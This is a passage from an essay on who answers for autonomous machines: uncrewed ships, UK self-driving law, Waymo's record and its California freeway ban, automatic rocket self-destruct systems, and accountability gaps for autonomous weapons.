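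This is practical at sea because ships are slow. Two ships heading straight for each other at 15 knots each have 12 minutes before they collide if they notice each other 6 nautical miles apart. The missile-defence crew in the earlier example had 50 seconds for twenty missiles.

A master ashore could still end up in a moral crumple zone. The code provides for some centres to run several ships, and its chapter on manning sets no limit on how many one master may command. One person could easily watch over eight ships in calm weather, but not if three of them got into trouble at once. The code calls for enough staff, "ample time and sufficient information", and it suggests that authorities may need to review a centre's approval when it takes on a second ship. How well this protects masters will depend largely on how strictly authorities carry out those reviews.

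It is harder to say why the code requires a master at all. The drafters may have had little choice, because the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea already requires every ship to be in the charge of one. A better reason is that a master gives people someone to hold responsible. If an uncrewed ship passed a dinghy full of people in distress, the master would have the duty to help under the code, and would have to judge how bad things were and what a ship without a crew could safely do. If the ship sailed on, the people in the dinghy, or their families, would know whose decision it was. But the shipping company could also answer for it, so the code shows that the person in charge does not have to be aboard, but not that accountability would fail without such a person.

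### From the driver to the company

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The government may authorise such cars if they can drive safely and legally, and must aim for them to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for keeping the car up to standard. This entity must be of good repute and financially sound, and it will appear in a public register. A person in the car who could drive but isn't driving commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. If there is no such person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems.

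The protection for users has limits. The car can demand that the user take over, and a user who doesn't do so within the set period can become liable for the driving again. That could recreate the problem of the inattentive safety driver, though the period must be long enough for the user to prepare, and the car must cope safely if the user doesn't respond. The Act would not have protected the safety driver in Tempe, whose job was to monitor the car.

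Suppose an authorised car runs a red light in Leeds and hits a cyclist. The Act asks whether a person who drove like that would have committed an offence, and assumes that nobody can prove anything about that imaginary driver's state of mind. This neatly avoids the difficulty that a machine has no intentions for a court to examine. If the answer is yes, the government can:

- suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation, or suspend it on suspicion while it investigates
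- order the company to make similar offences less likely
- order the company to compensate road users
- fine the company

It can also require the company to bring in an employee to answer questions. A company in this position is accountable in Bovens's sense.

Individuals can also go to prison under the Act, mainly for hiding information from the regulator. The maximum sentence for withholding safety information is five years, or 14 if the information would have revealed a greater risk of the kind of incident that went on to kill or seriously injure someone. A senior manager who agrees to the concealment is also guilty. The government can also require a company to nominate a person who answers for the accuracy of its information, as long as that person consents. If the information is false, the nominee is guilty unless they can prove they took proper care. This resembles Thompson's proposal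 to decide in advance who must answer, and it puts the people involved at greater legal risk for a cover-up than for an honest failure.

Compensation for the cyclist falls under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the cost from whoever was at fault. In *Liability to Licensing*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons expects this Act to remain the basis of civil liability.

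No crash has yet tested the whole scheme. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the scheme should be fully implemented in the second half of 2027. The government cannot authorise any cars until its safety principles take effect, and it was still consulting on a draft in the summer of 2026.

### Waymo's record and California's ban

In California, driverless taxis already carry passengers under permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The best-known operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

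Waymo has a very good safety record by its own analysis, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, against about 1,026 for comparable human drivers.

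A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, also favours the cars, but by a smaller margin. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, warns that crash data on driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but two separate analyses found one. Neither shows whether the cars would meet Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver, because the human averages include people who drive drunk or look at their phones.

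On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that nobody was hurt at the Highway 101 site and that there were no collisions.

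The order applied only to California freeways, not to city streets, but Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that this was the company's second halt to freeway rides that year.

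California held Waymo to account without finding a driver to blame. The DMV could look at how the cars behaved, judge that the company's corrections had not worked, and take away part of its permission to operate. It also acted before anyone was hurt, whereas courts rarely award damages until someone has been.

The remedy was also more effective because one company was behind every car. Three human drivers who enter a closure have probably made separate mistakes, so banning one does little about the others. Three cars running the same software may share a fault with the whole fleet, which makes that fault more dangerous than one person's bad driving, but a single order can take every affected car off the freeway.

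If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways even with this fault, the ban will cause some crashes by sending passengers back to those drivers. A regulator ought to consider that possibility. But an average over all roads is weak evidence about how the cars handle a freeway construction zone, where a mistake could kill a road worker. The DMV left the cars on city streets, so it distinguished between what they did well and what they did badly. Under Lee and See's idea of specificity, trust should follow the same distinction.

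The ban was an easier case than many, though, because no one was injured. It doesn't show whether a bereaved family would get an explanation as well as a payment.

### Rockets that destroy themselves

A rocket that strays off course can drop burning fuel and wreckage on a town. For decades, a safety officer followed each launch on a screen and could send a radio signal to destroy the rocket. Many rockets now carry software that makes this decision. SpaceX first relied on such a system as its main safeguard in February 2017, when a Falcon 9 launched supplies to the International Space Station.

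Automatic flight termination works like this:

1. Before the launch, engineers calculate where debris could fall and set boundaries that protect people on the ground.
2. They load the boundaries and rules into onboard computers that are separate from the ones steering the rocket.
3. During the flight, these computers use satellite navigation and motion sensors to keep calculating where the rocket would land if its engines stopped.
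4. If that point crosses a boundary, the system shuts down the engines or sets off explosive charges. It can also do so if it loses track of the rocket for too long.

A simplified example shows why a quick response matters. Suppose a rocket is 45 kilometres up and flying horizontally at 1,000 metres a second. If its engines stopped, it would fall for about 96 seconds and land about 96 kilometres ahead, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth. While the engines increase its speed by 20 metres a second every second, the landing point moves forward by about 1.9 kilometres a second. If a town lies 10 kilometres beyond the current landing point, a person or an automatic system has about five seconds to act.

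People set the boundaries, and the software checks whether the rocket has crossed one. Once the rocket is in flight, there may be nobody on the ground who can overrule the software. The launch company answers to the regulator, and US law requires it to have insurance or other means of paying for damage. Under a 1972 treaty, the state that launched the rocket must also pay for damage on the ground in another country, even if nobody was at fault.

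Few people have objected to this, for good reasons. The safety officer was already applying limits set in advance, so automation removed little human judgment. The software destroys only its owner's rocket and cargo, a serious loss but much better than hitting a town. It also works if the radio fails, which makes it safer than an officer who relies on a signal. These reasons are much weaker for a crewed rocket, where destroying the vehicle by mistake could kill the people on board.

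Automatic termination can still go wrong. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the charges went off but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded Starship, and the investigation led to a list of 63 corrective actions, including more testing of the termination system. Putting a safety officer back in charge would not have helped, because the decision to destroy the rocket was correct and the delay came after the charges went off.

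### Doing without an operator

Five features make it easier to accept a driverless car or a self-destroying rocket:

- The task is narrow enough for people to say what counts as a mistake.
- People can measure how well the machine performs.
- Everyone knows who owns or operates it.
- A regulator can suspend it.
- Victims can get compensation.

The first two can partly make up for each other. City driving is not a narrow task, but 270 million miles provide a lot of evidence about how well a machine does it. Rockets fly far less often, so there is less evidence from flights, but engineers can test a rule about boundaries thoroughly before launch.

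A good record can't make up for the lack of the other three features. If a very safe car injured someone and nobody knew whose it was, the victim would have no one to question or claim compensation from. If the owner were known but no regulator could suspend the cars, the company could pay for each crash without fixing the fault. Institutions have to provide those three features, however good the machine is.

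The civil rules count against the strong version of the institutional argument, which requires a person to take part in each grave decision. Britain and California allow cars, which can kill people, to drive without a human deciding when to brake. The rules support the weaker claim that somebody must have power over the operation and answer for it.

### What fails in war

Some military tasks, such as telling a drone from a medical flight, are arguably narrower than driving across San Francisco. But finding an enemy soldier in a village is a much broader task, because it may involve judging whether someone is fighting, surrendering or just carrying a spade.

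Performance is harder to measure for weapons than for civil vehicles. An enemy will change tactics to fool a weapon, a problem that a Waymo driving past a construction site doesn't face. Civil regulators can also inspect a crash site, but after a strike behind enemy lines there may be nobody to count the dead or check who they were. Failure is also harder to define, because a death that would plainly count as a failure for a taxi may be what a weapon was meant to cause.

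The owner of a weapon is usually a state, and people can often work out which one. But the state may not admit it, as Minab showed, or say which officer chose the target. The families of the dead may also have no insurer to claim from and no court that will hear them. A government could fix much of this by inspecting the sites of its strikes, publishing the results and paying compensation without waiting for proof of fault.

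The largest gap is in outside regulation. The IMO's code, for example, exempts warships, so a navy could operate an uncrewed ship without the master that the code would call for on a cargo ship of the same design. In most armed forces, the people who can suspend a weapon are in the same chain of command as those who want to use it. An independent body could have the power to suspend weapons, but suspending one during an attack might get people killed, whereas passengers could find another way to travel when California took Waymo's cars off its freeways.

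The air base in the earlier example has most of the other features. The air-defence system has a fairly narrow task, wreckage shows which aircraft it hit, the commander is known, and the government could compensate the families. But a regulator that found the system kept mistaking medical flights for drones could suspend it only if something else could defend the base. The air force would have to keep paying and training human crews, even though they make more mistakes than the machine and might never be needed.
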